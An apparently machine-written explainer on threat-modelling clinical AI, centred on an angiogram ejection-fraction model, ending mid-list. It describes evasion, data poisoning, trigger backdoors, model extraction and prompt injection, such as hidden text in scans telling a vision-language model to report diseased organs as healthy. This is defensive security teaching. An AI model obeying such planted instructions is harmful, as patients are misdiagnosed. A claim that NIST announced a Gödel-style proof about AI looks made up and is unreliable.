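# Writing a threat model for an AI system: deciding which attacks are in scope and recording the measures against each, with clinical AI as the main case

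## What a threat model is, and how a clinical AI system can be attacked

A threat model is a written analysis of who might attack a system, by what route, what harm would follow, and what measures the system's makers have taken to prevent, detect, limit or recover from an attack. Engineers at Microsoft were doing this kind of analysis by about 1999. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, began helping to run courses on it for manufacturers. Those courses led to the *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021), a handbook by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and MDIC, a medical device consortium. The playbook is not binding, but it usefully describes the finished document, which covers how the system should work, why the designers made the trade-offs they did, which threats remain, and what measures address them.

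In this vocabulary, a threat is the possibility of a bad event. Risk also includes how likely the event is and how much damage it would do.

### The four questions

Much of the modern practice hangs on four questions that Adam Shostack, a security consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, refined between 2006 and 2014:

- "What are we working on?" The team describes the system, often with a diagram.
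- "What can go wrong?" Here it collects the threats.
- "What are we going to do about it?" Each threat needs a response.
- "Did we do a good job?" The team looks back at whether the analysis was effective and worth the time it took.

*Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) defends the wording of the four questions almost word by word. "Working on" limits a team to the part it is changing now, whereas "building" would include everything it has ever built. "Do about it" allows responses other than a fix. A team can reduce a risk, eliminate it, accept it, or transfer it to another party, such as the hospital that buys the product. It can also decide against a feature and record why. Shostack's example is a company that collects photographs of identity cards at sign-up, never uses them again, and concludes that they are not worth the burden of securing.

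The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by a group of practitioners that includes Shostack, softens the fourth question by asking whether the team did a "good enough" job. Shostack grants that this wording helps beginners, but thinks it draws attention away from whether the work improves over the years.

He also holds that every threat model has a perspective, and that the work goes better when the team states it. The people who write a phone app should consider threats to the app, and the people who run its servers should consider threats to the servers. In clinical AI, the model's developer, the supplier of the platform it runs on and the hospital each control a different part of the system. If each assumes that a threat is another's problem, nobody takes measures against it.

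### The path of one medical image

*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system installed at six Canadian sites. At the Montreal Heart Institute, it processes every coronary angiogram, an X-ray video of the arteries that feed the heart. One of its models, CathEF, uses that video to estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. Doctors use this number to decide on treatment after a suspected heart attack.

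The video goes from the scanner to the hospital's picture archive. Roughly every 60 seconds, PACS-AI checks the archive, uses the studies' labels to pick out suitable ones, and copies them to a local image server called Orthanc. Rules then determine which models to run. Each model sits in a container, a package that holds the software and everything it needs to run. CathEF takes about four seconds. The platform writes the result back into the archive as a report, and the cardiologist opens it in the same viewer as the images.

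To analyse a path like this, MITRE and MDIC suggest a data flow diagram, which uses five symbols. An external entity is anything outside the maker's control, such as the scanner or the cardiologist's computer. A process is code that is running, such as the model. The archive and the Orthanc server are data stores, and the arrows between these parts are data flows. The fifth symbol is the trust boundary, a dashed outline that separates parts the team trusts to different degrees.

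Trust boundaries record the team's assumptions and need not match any piece of equipment. MITRE and MDIC recommend drawing one wherever there is a login or a firewall, and wherever an outsider's data or code comes in. They recommend a closed shape because a single line can hide a flow that runs around its end. A boundary with no arrow across it is also worth checking, because an intruder might cross it even if legitimate users don't.

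The archive is a good place to test such assumptions. Hospitals move images with DICOM, a 1993 standard that covers both the files and the network connections between machines. Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is That Really My X-Ray?* that the standard makes user authentication optional and lets servers ignore credentials. Machines identify themselves by names that are sent in plain text and are easy to fake. On most servers, a client that gets a connection can search for patients, copy their images, or store new files, including falsified ones. When Yaben and colleagues scanned the internet in January 2026, they found 3,979 DICOM services that used no encryption and accepted connections from strangers, after filtering out decoys and other noise that had inflated the count. The filtering cut the apparent total by 39%. For ethical reasons they only tested whether they could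 connect, so the figure doesn't show what a stranger could have reached through each service. Still, a developer who treats the archive as trusted should have a reason for doing so.

The boundaries protect assets, which are things an attacker could damage, steal or misuse. Every DICOM file contains some, because it holds the patient's name, date of birth and clinical details alongside the image. The model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, are also an asset. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to start from assets and warns that teams tend to under-protect abstract ones such as trust and correctness. For a cardiologist about to act on an ejection fraction, the most important asset is probably the correctness of that number.

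A model can be attacked long before it is used on patients. Developers gather training images, train the model, save its weights to a file and send that file to the hospital, followed later by updates. *AI Threats*, a chapter of a security book from No Starch Press, divides this process into two zones, development and production, with a boundary between them. The development zone is often easier to attack because engineers there load outside data and third-party libraries into experimental code, and whatever they bring in can pass into production with the finished model. An attacker who alters the weights file in transit can change what the clinician sees without altering any images. If updates install automatically without being checked, the same attack remains possible after launch.

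PACS-AI has most of these entrances. Its viewer and image server come from outside open-source projects, and independent teams integrated many of its models. When a clinician corrects an outline drawn by a model, the platform logs the correction, and developers can reuse it for retraining. The clinician's viewer is therefore also a way into the training data, and a diagram showing only diagnosis would omit this route. Kadoury and colleagues audited their own collection of models and found several weight files missing and one description that named the wrong type of image. These errors were accidental, and the team caught them before any affected model reached clinical display. Checking that files match their descriptions might also catch a substituted file.

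### The kinds of attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a common vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. NIST (2025) separates attacks made during training from attacks on a model already in use.

Evasion attacks happen while a trained model is in use. The attacker alters an input so that the model gives a wrong output, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to redraw chest X-rays subtly until classifiers misread them. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In a test for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, scores fell to between 0.39 and 0.56, while clinicians read 95.9% of the altered images as they had before. When the test covered many diseases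 at once, that share dropped to 73.8%. About a quarter of those images had therefore changed for human readers too, which makes it harder to call a changed answer from the model an error. The method works backwards through the classifier's own calculations, so it needs a white-box attacker, who knows the model's internals. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs.

One reason to attack a clinical AI system is money. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) credits Finlayson and colleagues (2019) with the first systematic account of such attacks in medicine, and gives the example of fraudulent insurance claims that a misled model might approve.

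In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data, and the resulting model misbehaves for everyone who uses it. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical insider who adds about 250 doctored images to a training set of a million, causing the model to miss early lung cancers in certain groups of patients. The paper's eight attack scenarios are also hypothetical, but the number of images is consistent with the experiments it reviews, in which 100 to 500 poisoned samples could be enough and the absolute number mattered more than the share of the data. A radiology technician or research coordinator could add that many during ordinary work.

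A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. NIST gives a small square of white pixels as an example of a trigger. A pneumonia detector with this backdoor would classify ordinary X-rays correctly, and so pass ordinary validation, but it would label any X-ray containing the square as normal. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or editing the model's weights.

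Model extraction means copying a model by using its outputs. A rival with an account could send thousands of angiograms to an ejection-fraction model and train an imitation on the estimates it returns. An attacker could also use the copy to practise evading the original, since Pal and colleagues note that adversarial changes made for one chest X-ray model can carry over to another. Model inversion recovers information about the training data. NIST uses the term data reconstruction for rebuilding the data itself, and membership inference for working out whether a given record was in the training set. If a model was trained only on patients with a particular cancer, membership inference can reveal a person's diagnosis.

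In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in the text, images or records given to a language model, and the model follows them. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, added text, some of it tiny or nearly invisible, to pictures of 18 confirmed cancers. The text told the model to describe the organ but state that it looked healthy. GPT-4o missed 22% of the lesions in the clean images and 89% with the instruction present. An attacker can add such text before an image reaches the hospital, because outside clinics supply many scans, sometimes on a disc. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested a similar attack on surgical video. They identify the connection between the endoscopy unit and the model as the likely point of attack.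 Text shown throughout the clip cut the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0.80 to 0.50.

Newer models have replaced these, so the percentages will go out of date. Microsoft's explanation, that such models take in instructions and data as one stream, will probably hold for longer. CathEF receives only video and returns a number, so its developer could exclude prompt injection from the threat model, citing only that reason. PACS-AI can also run MedGemma, a vision-language model that drafts chest X-ray reports, and excluding prompt injection would be wrong for that model.

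A software supply chain attack corrupts a component before the victim installs it. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) describes an attacker who places a model weights file containing a backdoor in a compromised repository. Hospitals that download the file install the backdoor themselves, so the attacker never has to access their networks. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that one poisoned commercial model could reach 50 to 200 institutions, but nobody has documented such a case.

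Attackers can also disrupt a clinical AI system through ordinary intrusion, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. In 2024, ransomware attacks on the hospital group Ascension and the payments company Change Healthcare forced hospitals to cancel procedures, divert ambulances and go back to paper charts. If criminals encrypt the picture archive, CathEF has no images to analyze. NIST reasonably leaves such attacks out of its taxonomy because older cybersecurity lists cover them, but a developer who treats that taxonomy as the complete list of threats to a product will miss them. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* covers both ordinary intrusion and attacks on machine learning, and treats the latter as additional ways in for the same adversary.

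### Accidents, and the safety file

Many failures in clinical AI systems involve no attacker. Over about six weeks in the summer of 2026, PACS-AI in Montreal generated 607 jobs, and 92 of them failed, all because the study contained no video of the kind the model needed. Dataset shift is a slower kind of failure, in which a model's accuracy falls, often unnoticed, as patients, scanners and clinical habits become less like those in its training data.

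Sources disagree on whether a threat model should cover accidents. NIST excludes plain inaccuracy from its subject. Microsoft wants accidental misuse included, for instance when users rely on wrong outputs because the design makes errors hard to spot. Either choice can work if the document states it. The distinction still matters for choosing measures, because an attacker, unlike a drifting patient population, can study the alarm system and adjust to it. Errors alone do not show whether the cause was an accident or an attack. In the invented lung cancer case, the errors resembled known disparities in care, and nobody suspected sabotage for years. Monitoring for drift is useful against both, provided that somebody checks where the data came from before attributing an alarm to drift.

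Device manufacturers need a threat model in addition to the safety risk file they already keep, usually under the international standard ISO 14971. The standard rates each hazard by the severity of the harm and the probability that it will occur. A manufacturer can estimate how often a cable fails, but it has no comparable way to estimate how often a criminal will decide to attack. MITRE and MDIC call such estimates difficult and misleading, and they point to FDA guidance that suggests judging exploitability instead, meaning how easily an attacker could use a weakness.

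Some harms, such as the theft of model weights or the leak of a scan, also don't fit naturally in a safety file because they don't physically injure patients. For this reason AAMI TIR57, an industry report on security risk for medical devices, recommends separate processes for safety and security, though an industry-wide security plan leaves the choice to the manufacturer. Either way, manufacturers have to coordinate the two closely, because a measure in one can create a hazard in the other. For example, a password that keeps out intruders may also delay a nurse in an emergency.

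### What the writer has to decide

After drawing a diagram and understanding the kinds of attack, the writer has to choose what to include, what to record and what to tell a reviewer. Methods for listing threats and regulators' own lists help with the first choice, but somebody still has to set the scope. MITRE and MDIC advise writing down both what is in scope and what is out of scope. A reader can then check whether a document that puts insiders in scope includes any insider threats, and a partner can see the gap and perhaps fill it if insiders are out of scope.

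The record has to show whether the team eliminated, reduced, accepted or transferred each threat. MITRE and MDIC worry about teams accepting or transferring threats without saying so. A team that does nothing about a threat has accepted it, and a team that relies on the hospital's firewall has transferred it, whether or not anyone told the hospital.

A reviewer, unlike the team, cannot fill gaps in the threat model from memory. If the team declined a measure that would obviously have reduced the risk, MITRE and MDIC ask for an explanation that hospitals, patients and regulators could accept. They also warn against understating the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the measures are in place. For example, a developer who leaves DICOM authentication to the hospital needs to say so clearly enough that the hospital's engineers know to switch it on.

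## Defining the attacker and deciding what is in scope

Whether an attack belongs in a threat model depends partly on who might carry it out. An outside clinic that sends scans on a disc, a technician who handles training data and a stranger on the hospital network can each do different things to the same model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker by goals, knowledge and capabilities. The paper is for researchers who test defences against evasion, but the description works for other attacks too.

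### Goal, knowledge and capability

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the particular wrong answer the attacker wants. Often only errors in one direction help the attacker. For example, an insurer's decision to pay for an implanted defibrillator often depends on the patient having a low ejection fraction, so someone trying to get that payment for a patient with a healthy heart needs CathEF to report a low value.

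White-box and black-box are the usual labels for an attacker's knowledge, but they leave out a lot of detail. One black-box attacker might see the model's probabilities, another only its final answer, and a third might get just a handful of queries. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that researchers often use the same label for different attackers, so it is clearer to list what the attacker has access to. They also say that in a convincing threat model, the attacker should at least know the model's architecture and training algorithm and be able to query it.

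Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of security, is to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and to keep secret only something small, such as an encryption key. Carlini and colleagues set two conditions for such a secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily after a leak, and an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. A clinical model's weights do badly on both conditions, because replacing them means retraining and revalidating the model, and an attacker may be able to build a working copy through extraction. A developer who relies on the weights staying secret is therefore making a weak assumption.

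Capability is what the attacker can change. An attacker with no limits could simply edit the weights, and no defence against altered images would help. The developer has to set some limit, and it should match somebody real. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, distinguish five levels of freedom:

- Indistinguishable change: the attacker starts from a given image and can make only changes that a person could not detect.
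- Content-preserving change: the alterations can be obvious, as long as the image still shows the same thing.
- Non-suspicious input: the attacker can supply any image that looks real to a person.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker can supply anything that carries the necessary content, as a spam email has to carry its advertisement.
- Unconstrained input: anything goes.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would need to make a change indistinguishable from the original input. They found no compelling example, although much of the research on defences assumed something close to it. In medicine, a cardiologist views the same video as the model but usually has no untouched copy for comparison, so the altered video only has to pass as a real angiogram. An insurance fraudster has even more freedom and could submit another person's angiogram.

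### Evasion as a formula

Let f be the model, x an image and y the correct answer. The attacker looks for a change d that meets two conditions:

size(d) ≤ e, and f(x + d) ≠ y

That definition is for an untargeted attack. For a targeted attack, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) replaces the second condition with f(x + d) = y*, where y* is the answer the attacker wants. CathEF returns a percentage, so its developer also needs to set a tolerance, since an estimate of 54% for a true 55% is hardly an error. With |f(x + d) − y| > 10 as the second condition, only errors of more than ten percentage points would count.

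A common measure of the size of d is the largest change to any single pixel. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), then e = 8/255 means that no pixel's value can change by more than 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

A model's robust accuracy at e is the share of test images that it gets right under the worst permitted d. Testers can estimate ordinary accuracy from a few hundred images, but robust accuracy is much harder to measure because, as Carlini and colleagues note, finding the worst d exactly is usually intractable. Testers instead run the best attacks they can, so the figure they report is an upper limit that a better attack may lower.

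### One model, different verdicts

A made-up model shows why a robustness claim needs both a value of e and a description of what the attacker knows. The model takes a chest X-ray of 100 by 100 pixels, multiplies each of the 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. It reports disease if the total is above zero. The X-ray of one patient with the disease scores 2.

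An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by e and brightens every other pixel by e. Each change lowers the score by 0.01e, so together they lower it by 100e, assuming no pixel is already too close to black or white to move. The diagnosis flips once e passes 0.02, or about five steps out of 255.

A second attacker knows nothing about the model and moves each pixel up or down by e at random. Most of these changes cancel out. The standard deviation of the total change in the score is 0.01 × e × √10,000 = e, so the score barely changes.

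| Attacker | e = 4/255 | e = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the weights | Score falls to 0.43, "disease" | Score falls to −1.14, "healthy" |
| Changes pixels at random | Score stays near 2, "disease" | Score stays near 2, "disease" |

A buyer learns very little from a claim that a model withstood attack unless the claim includes both the size of the changes tested and how they were chosen. A developer could truthfully say that the model withstood changes of 8/255 even if those changes were only random, or that it withstood an attacker who knew the weights even if that attacker's changes were limited to 4/255.

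The number of queries the attacker can make also matters. An attacker who sees the exact score can work out every weight in 10,001 queries by changing one pixel at a time, and can then attack as effectively as someone who knew the weights from the start. A cap of 1,000 queries would defeat that method, but a more efficient one might still work.

Even when the developer states both e and the attacker's knowledge, e limits only one kind of change. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then available for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Its designers had built it for e = 0.3, and nobody had broken it within that limit. When the attacker could change the background freely but not the digit, the defence failed every time. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked well. This attack took a median of six queries and required no knowledge of the model's weights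 or training data.

A developer also cannot reuse a value of e chosen for another kind of image. According to Carlini and colleagues, people can often still read an MNIST digit at 0.3, while 0.2 makes most pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, unrecognisable. At 0.5 an attacker can turn any image solid grey, so a claim that a model does better than guessing at that level must be wrong. In a chest X-ray, a faint nodule may differ from the lung around it by only a few grey steps, so a change with a small d could erase the nodule from the image. Shifting the whole image sideways by one pixel usually produces a large d but makes no difference to a radiologist. The developer needs to have clinicians look at the altered images, as Pal and colleagues did.

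### Listing the candidate threats

After describing its attackers, the team needs to list what they might do. STRIDE, a checklist developed at Microsoft in 1999, is probably the best-known starting point. The letters stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one shouldn't have).

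The analyst goes through the data flow diagram one element at a time. In the usual scheme, all six categories apply to a process, but only spoofing and repudiation apply to an external entity. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to data stores and data flows. A simple diagram of CathEF's path might have two external entities, two processes, two data stores and seven flows, which gives 43 combinations to consider. One of them is spoofing of the scanner, which belongs on the list because DICOM names are easy to fake.

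STRIDE works less well when the attacker stays within permitted access. Suppose an outside clinic sends a subtly altered angiogram. The sender is genuine, the file arrives exactly as the clinic sent it, and nobody gains extra rights. An analyst who already knows about evasion will file this under tampering, but others may not think of it from the checklist. Membership inference can be missed in the same way, since the information leaks through ordinary answers to permitted queries. STRIDE also depends on the diagram, so if the team hasn't drawn the training process, the analyst won't find poisoning there.

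Attack trees, which the security writer Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999, start from the attacker's goal. For example, the goal might be a falsely low ejection fraction in one patient's record. The attacker could alter the video before CathEF reads it, replace the weights file, or edit the finished report. Each option becomes a branch with its own steps. The analyst estimates the effort each step takes, adds up the steps that an attacker must complete together, and picks the branch that takes the least effort. Suppose it takes five days to get onto the hospital network, one day to gain write access to the archive and twenty days to craft a convincing change to the video. Altering the video then takes 26 days, while editing the report takes six because it skips the crafting.

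Trees are good at exposing shortcuts like this, but they contain only what the author thought of. A tree about falsified results won't cover stolen patient data, which needs its own tree.

Catalogues can fill some of these gaps. NIST's 2025 taxonomy, AI 100-2, has separate lists for predictive models such as CathEF and generative models such as MedGemma, so a team analysing PACS-AI needs both. For predictive models, it groups attacks by whether they damage availability, integrity or privacy, and then by what the attacker must control. A team can therefore start with the access an attacker has and find the attacks it allows. An attacker who can only send queries might still try model extraction, membership inference or black-box evasion. The taxonomy also covers energy-latency attacks, which use inputs that make the model take far more time or power than usual.

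Besides leaving out ordinary intrusion, the taxonomy does not recommend how much risk to tolerate, and NIST describes its terms as a starting point rather than a complete list. In November NIST (2026) released a draft successor that concentrates on agentic systems, which use tools to act on their own, and adds an index of attacks on them. The draft is open for comment until December 18.

MITRE ATLAS follows the stages of an intrusion. Release 2026.07 lists 16 tactics, the attacker's intermediate aims, with specific techniques under them (MITRE ATLAS, 2026). Fourteen of the tactics link to counterparts in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary intrusion. The other two, gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, are specific to AI. A team still needs ATT&CK for threats such as ransomware. ATT&CK's October release has 227 techniques for enterprise networks alone (MITRE ATT&CK,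 *Updates*, 2026).

Each ATLAS technique also has a maturity label, which MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines as the level of evidence behind its use. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, and the stronger labels are "Demonstrated" and "Realized". The label doesn't measure harm. For example, collecting public model files and datasets is "Realized", but doesn't harm patients by itself. A low label is also weak evidence of safety, because people have to notice and report an attack before a catalogue can list it as a real case.

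A threat model should state which release of ATLAS it uses, because ATLAS changes quickly. It had 15 tactics in September 2025 and has since added one for intruders who move between AI components. Neither catalogue covers what a wrong ejection fraction would do to a patient, so a cardiology team has to add that itself. A sensible order is to apply STRIDE to the whole diagram, draw trees for the worst harms, and then check the catalogues for anything missed.

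### Choosing what to include

A good place to start is what each attacker can reach, because this can rule out a threat altogether. White-box evasion, for example, requires both the model's weights and a way to feed the model an altered image. The team should check access separately for each attacker, since someone with no access to the network may still be able to hand over an altered image on a disc. Researchers have surveyed practitioners about how much access real attackers tend to have.

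The next consideration is what would happen to the patient. Microsoft objects to the common practice of multiplying impact by likelihood, because a low likelihood can make a severe harm look negligible. It recommends using impact to set the priority and likelihood to choose the kind of response. Part of its argument is that a one-in-a-million failure may occur thousands of times a day in a global product. That part is weaker for a hospital system, since PACS-AI would need about 190 years to reach a million jobs at its Montreal rate.

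A better reason to distrust low likelihoods here is that attackers look for rare failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. An attacker who searches for it may find it and can then use it repeatedly.

Exploitability, which the FDA prefers to probability, takes more technical judgement. Carlini and colleagues report that black-box attacks on image classifiers can need more than 100,000 queries. CathEF would take 4.6 days to process that many. The delay alone would not stop a patient attacker, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner say that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not increase robustness. But 100,000 unexpected angiograms would be hard to miss at a site that runs about a hundred jobs a week, so the team should have somebody watch the volume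 and rely on that.

Gilmer and colleagues add a test that research on evasion often skips: whether the attacker has an easier way to get the same result. A common example in that research is a stop sign with subtle markings that make a self-driving car misread it. Knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Similarly, they argue that ordinary forgery may be more attractive than altering a cheque to fool a bank's software, because a teller who looks at the image of the altered cheque will notice that the amount is wrong.

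The tree for CathEF contains such a shortcut, because anyone who can write to the archive could edit the report and would have little reason to spend weeks on the video. An outside clinic with a disc can't edit the report, so evasion stays on the list for that attacker. An insurance fraudster with several genuine scans may not need to alter anything, and could just submit the one that the model misreads. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Any model that makes mistakes is open to it, and a defence that lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs makes it easier.

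A hospital has reason to deal with the easier route first, but it should keep the harder one in the threat model because that route remains open after authentication closes the easier one. Some attackers will also make an extra effort to be stealthy. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a subtle attack is easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer.

### Reasons for leaving a threat out

"Out of scope" can mean several things, and a reviewer needs to know which. The strongest reason to exclude an attack is that the design makes it impossible, as with prompt injection against CathEF, because anyone can check that against the architecture. The exclusion holds only while the design stays the same, so adding a language model that reads the patient's notes would bring prompt injection back into scope.

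Other attacks would work, but the team excludes them because it assumes that nobody is in a position to carry them out. It might assume that hospital administrators are honest, or that nobody outside the company has the model's weights. These exclusions need the most scrutiny, because nothing in the product enforces the assumptions behind them. It helps to record what would prove each assumption wrong, such as the weights file appearing on a public site.

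The developer can also transfer responsibility for a threat to the hospital, as with DICOM authentication. But if the hospital's equipment doesn't support authentication, the developer has accepted the risk on the hospital's behalf.

Accepting a risk can be reasonable. For example, the developer might decide that a licensed hospital could use CathEF's answers to copy it, but that the loss would be commercial and a contract is enough protection. The record should give that reasoning and name whoever made the decision. Accepting a risk of harm to patients needs a much stronger justification. Microsoft advises teams to rethink a feature if they cannot defend it without unacceptable harm to the people it affects.

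A threat that the team accepts or passes to another party is still part of the analysis, even though the team takes no measure of its own against it. Calling the threat "out of scope" can hide the fact that the attack works.

Finally, another entry may already cover the threat. NIST's index for generative models lists prompt injection under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. One entry is enough if its measures deal with all four consequences, but they may not. For example, a filter that stops MedGemma from calling a diseased lung healthy could still let the model reveal another patient's details.

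All of these reasons can go out of date, so each exclusion in a threat model should have a date and a list of changes that would reopen it. In June, NIST (2026) made a broader case for security based on continuous monitoring and updating, announcing a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI.

### Why the boundary has to be written down

Suppose a developer claims that CathEF is "secure against adversarial attack", and a researcher fools it with a visibly altered video. The developer can reply that the claim covered only invisible changes. If the researcher then uses the weights to craft an invisible change, the developer can reply that real attackers don't have the weights. The developer can keep narrowing the claim in this way, so no experiment can disprove it. Taken literally, though, the claim also covers an attacker who overwrites the weights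 file, so it is false before anyone runs a test. Carlini and colleagues make the same argument about defences in general, writing that without a threat model, proposals are often "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable".

A written boundary also restricts testers. If a developer claims robustness to changes up to a stated size, Carlini and colleagues hold that a larger change does not count as breaking the defence, because the developer never claimed to resist it. The larger change may still show that the defence isn't much use in practice. A reviewer therefore has to settle both whether the claim holds inside the boundary and whether the boundary suits the product.

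A developer can keep narrowing the scope until the system passes, and this does happen. *Omni* (2020) proposes a defence that combines several models. Its written threat model assumes that attackers know about the defence but excludes adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat that particular defence. This is odd, because an attacker who knows about a defence would presumably try to get around it. Carlini and colleagues had argued a year earlier that tests without adaptive attacks are of very limited use.

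But because *Omni* states its exclusion of adaptive attacks, a reader can cite the argument against it and ask for the missing test. If the paper had reported the same results without mentioning adaptive attacks, a reader would have had to reconstruct the experiments to find the gap. Gilmer and colleagues found much the same rules in more than fifty papers on defences, but many of the papers did not state them clearly, so the group had to infer them from how the researchers had run their tests.

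The reply holds only if somebody reads the exclusion, understands why it matters and has the power to insist on a change, and a small hospital buying its first imaging model may have nobody like that. A developer can also bury an important exclusion among many trivial ones. Gilmer and colleagues offer a partial remedy by asking researchers to justify any set of limits on the attacker with at least one convincing real example. For a clinical product, the obvious source of examples is how hospitals will use it. If they accept scans on disc from outside clinics, a scope that assumes every image comes from the hospital's own scanner is wrong, even if the model performs well within it.

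## What regulators ask a threat model to contain

A small hospital may have nobody who can challenge a badly chosen scope, but a regulator can, because it can keep the product off the market. In the United States, the manufacturer of a diagnostic model usually has to send the FDA a premarket submission, which the agency reviews before the device goes on sale. The FDA's guidance on what to include is good evidence of what its reviewers look for, but much weaker evidence that a recommended measure stops an attacker.

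These documents differ in legal force. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is law, so manufacturers must comply with it. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on February 3, is final guidance. In guidance, "should" marks a recommendation, and a manufacturer can take another approach that satisfies the law. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a draft released for comment. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, from August 2026, is a discussion paper in which the agency asks for opinions and proposes no policy.

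The FDA's guidance on AI devices was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Developers shouldn't cite it as a requirement, but it is worth following because the FDA based it partly on its experience of reviewing AI devices.

Final FDA guidance isn't binding, but it can determine whether a device is cleared for sale. Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed against a newly identified threat. The agency might ask for more data, and if the data were inadequate, it would probably not find the software substantially equivalent.

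### Section 524B and cyber devices

Congress added section 524B in December 2022, and it took effect for new submissions on March 29, 2023. It applies to a "cyber device", which is a device that includes software validated, installed or authorised by the manufacturer, can connect to the internet, and has technological characteristics that could be vulnerable to cyber threats.

The FDA considers the second condition met if a device can connect by any means, whether or not the manufacturer intended it to. Even a USB port that a technician uses briefly for servicing is enough. A model like CathEF, which receives videos over a hospital network, would almost certainly qualify if its maker sold it in the United States.

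The manufacturer of a cyber device must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after launch. The plan must include a procedure for handling flaws that outsiders report and telling users about them, known as coordinated disclosure. The manufacturer must also maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure. It must patch known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular, justified cycle, and critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. It must also supply a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the device's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components.

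The FDA's guidance recommends threat modelling as part of the evidence that a manufacturer's processes provide the assurance the law requires, although none of these duties mentions a threat model. "Related systems" include update servers and connections to hospital networks, so the maker of a model like CathEF can't limit its analysis to the container that holds the model.

The guidance on changes to existing devices fits AI less well. The FDA expects less documentation when a change is unlikely to affect security, and one of its examples is an algorithm change that leaves the architecture, software structure and connectivity the same. A developer who retrained CathEF on new angiograms could argue that the new weights fit this description, even though retraining is when poisoned data would enter the model. The FDA intends to consider known security concerns whatever the type of change, but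 a developer would be wise to revisit the threat model at each retraining without waiting for a reviewer to ask.

### What goes into the threat model

The FDA asks that the threat model identify risks and measures across the whole "medical device system", which includes the hospital network and any connected devices. The threat model should also inform the risk ratings before and after each measure.

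The manufacturer should also state its assumptions about the system and the setting where people will use it. For example, the FDA says manufacturers should treat hospital networks as hostile and assume that an attacker controls the network and can alter, drop and replay packets (the small units in which data travels).

For CathEF, each of these powers calls for a different measure. An attacker who alters packets could change the video on its way to the model, or the ejection fraction on its way back. A digital signature would reveal the change. To detect a replay, in which the attacker resends a genuine message from an earlier examination, the receiver also needs a timestamp or a counter, because the old signature is still valid. A signature can't stop an attacker from dropping packets, but the hospital can notice the loss by comparing the number of studies sent with the number of results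 returned.

A manufacturer could state a milder assumption than the FDA's example, but it would need a good reason. In a footnote, the agency asks manufacturers to control risks for the worst environment they expect, such as the least secure network configuration. Yaben and colleagues found thousands of DICOM services that accepted connections from strangers, so the assumption that imaging networks are closed would be hard to defend.

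The FDA says the threat model should cover the device's whole life, because a traditional safety assessment might overlook risks at some stages. The stages run from the supply chain and manufacturing through deployment, connection to other devices, and updates to decommissioning. For PACS-AI, the supply chain includes the open-source image server and the models that independent teams contributed. Decommissioning matters because a discarded server might still hold model weights and patients' videos.

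The FDA lets manufacturers choose their method of threat modelling, or combine several, but asks them to explain the choice. It refers them to the MITRE and MDIC playbook as an educational resource. For CathEF, the team could explain that STRIDE finds a spoofed scanner more readily than a subtly altered video, and name the catalogue they used to find attacks of the second kind. Saying only that STRIDE is widely used would not give a reviewer anything to check.

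The FDA also asks for at least four kinds of "architecture view", meaning diagrams with explanatory text:

- The global system view shows the device and all its internal and external connections.
- The multi-patient harm view deals with attacks that could hurt many people at once.
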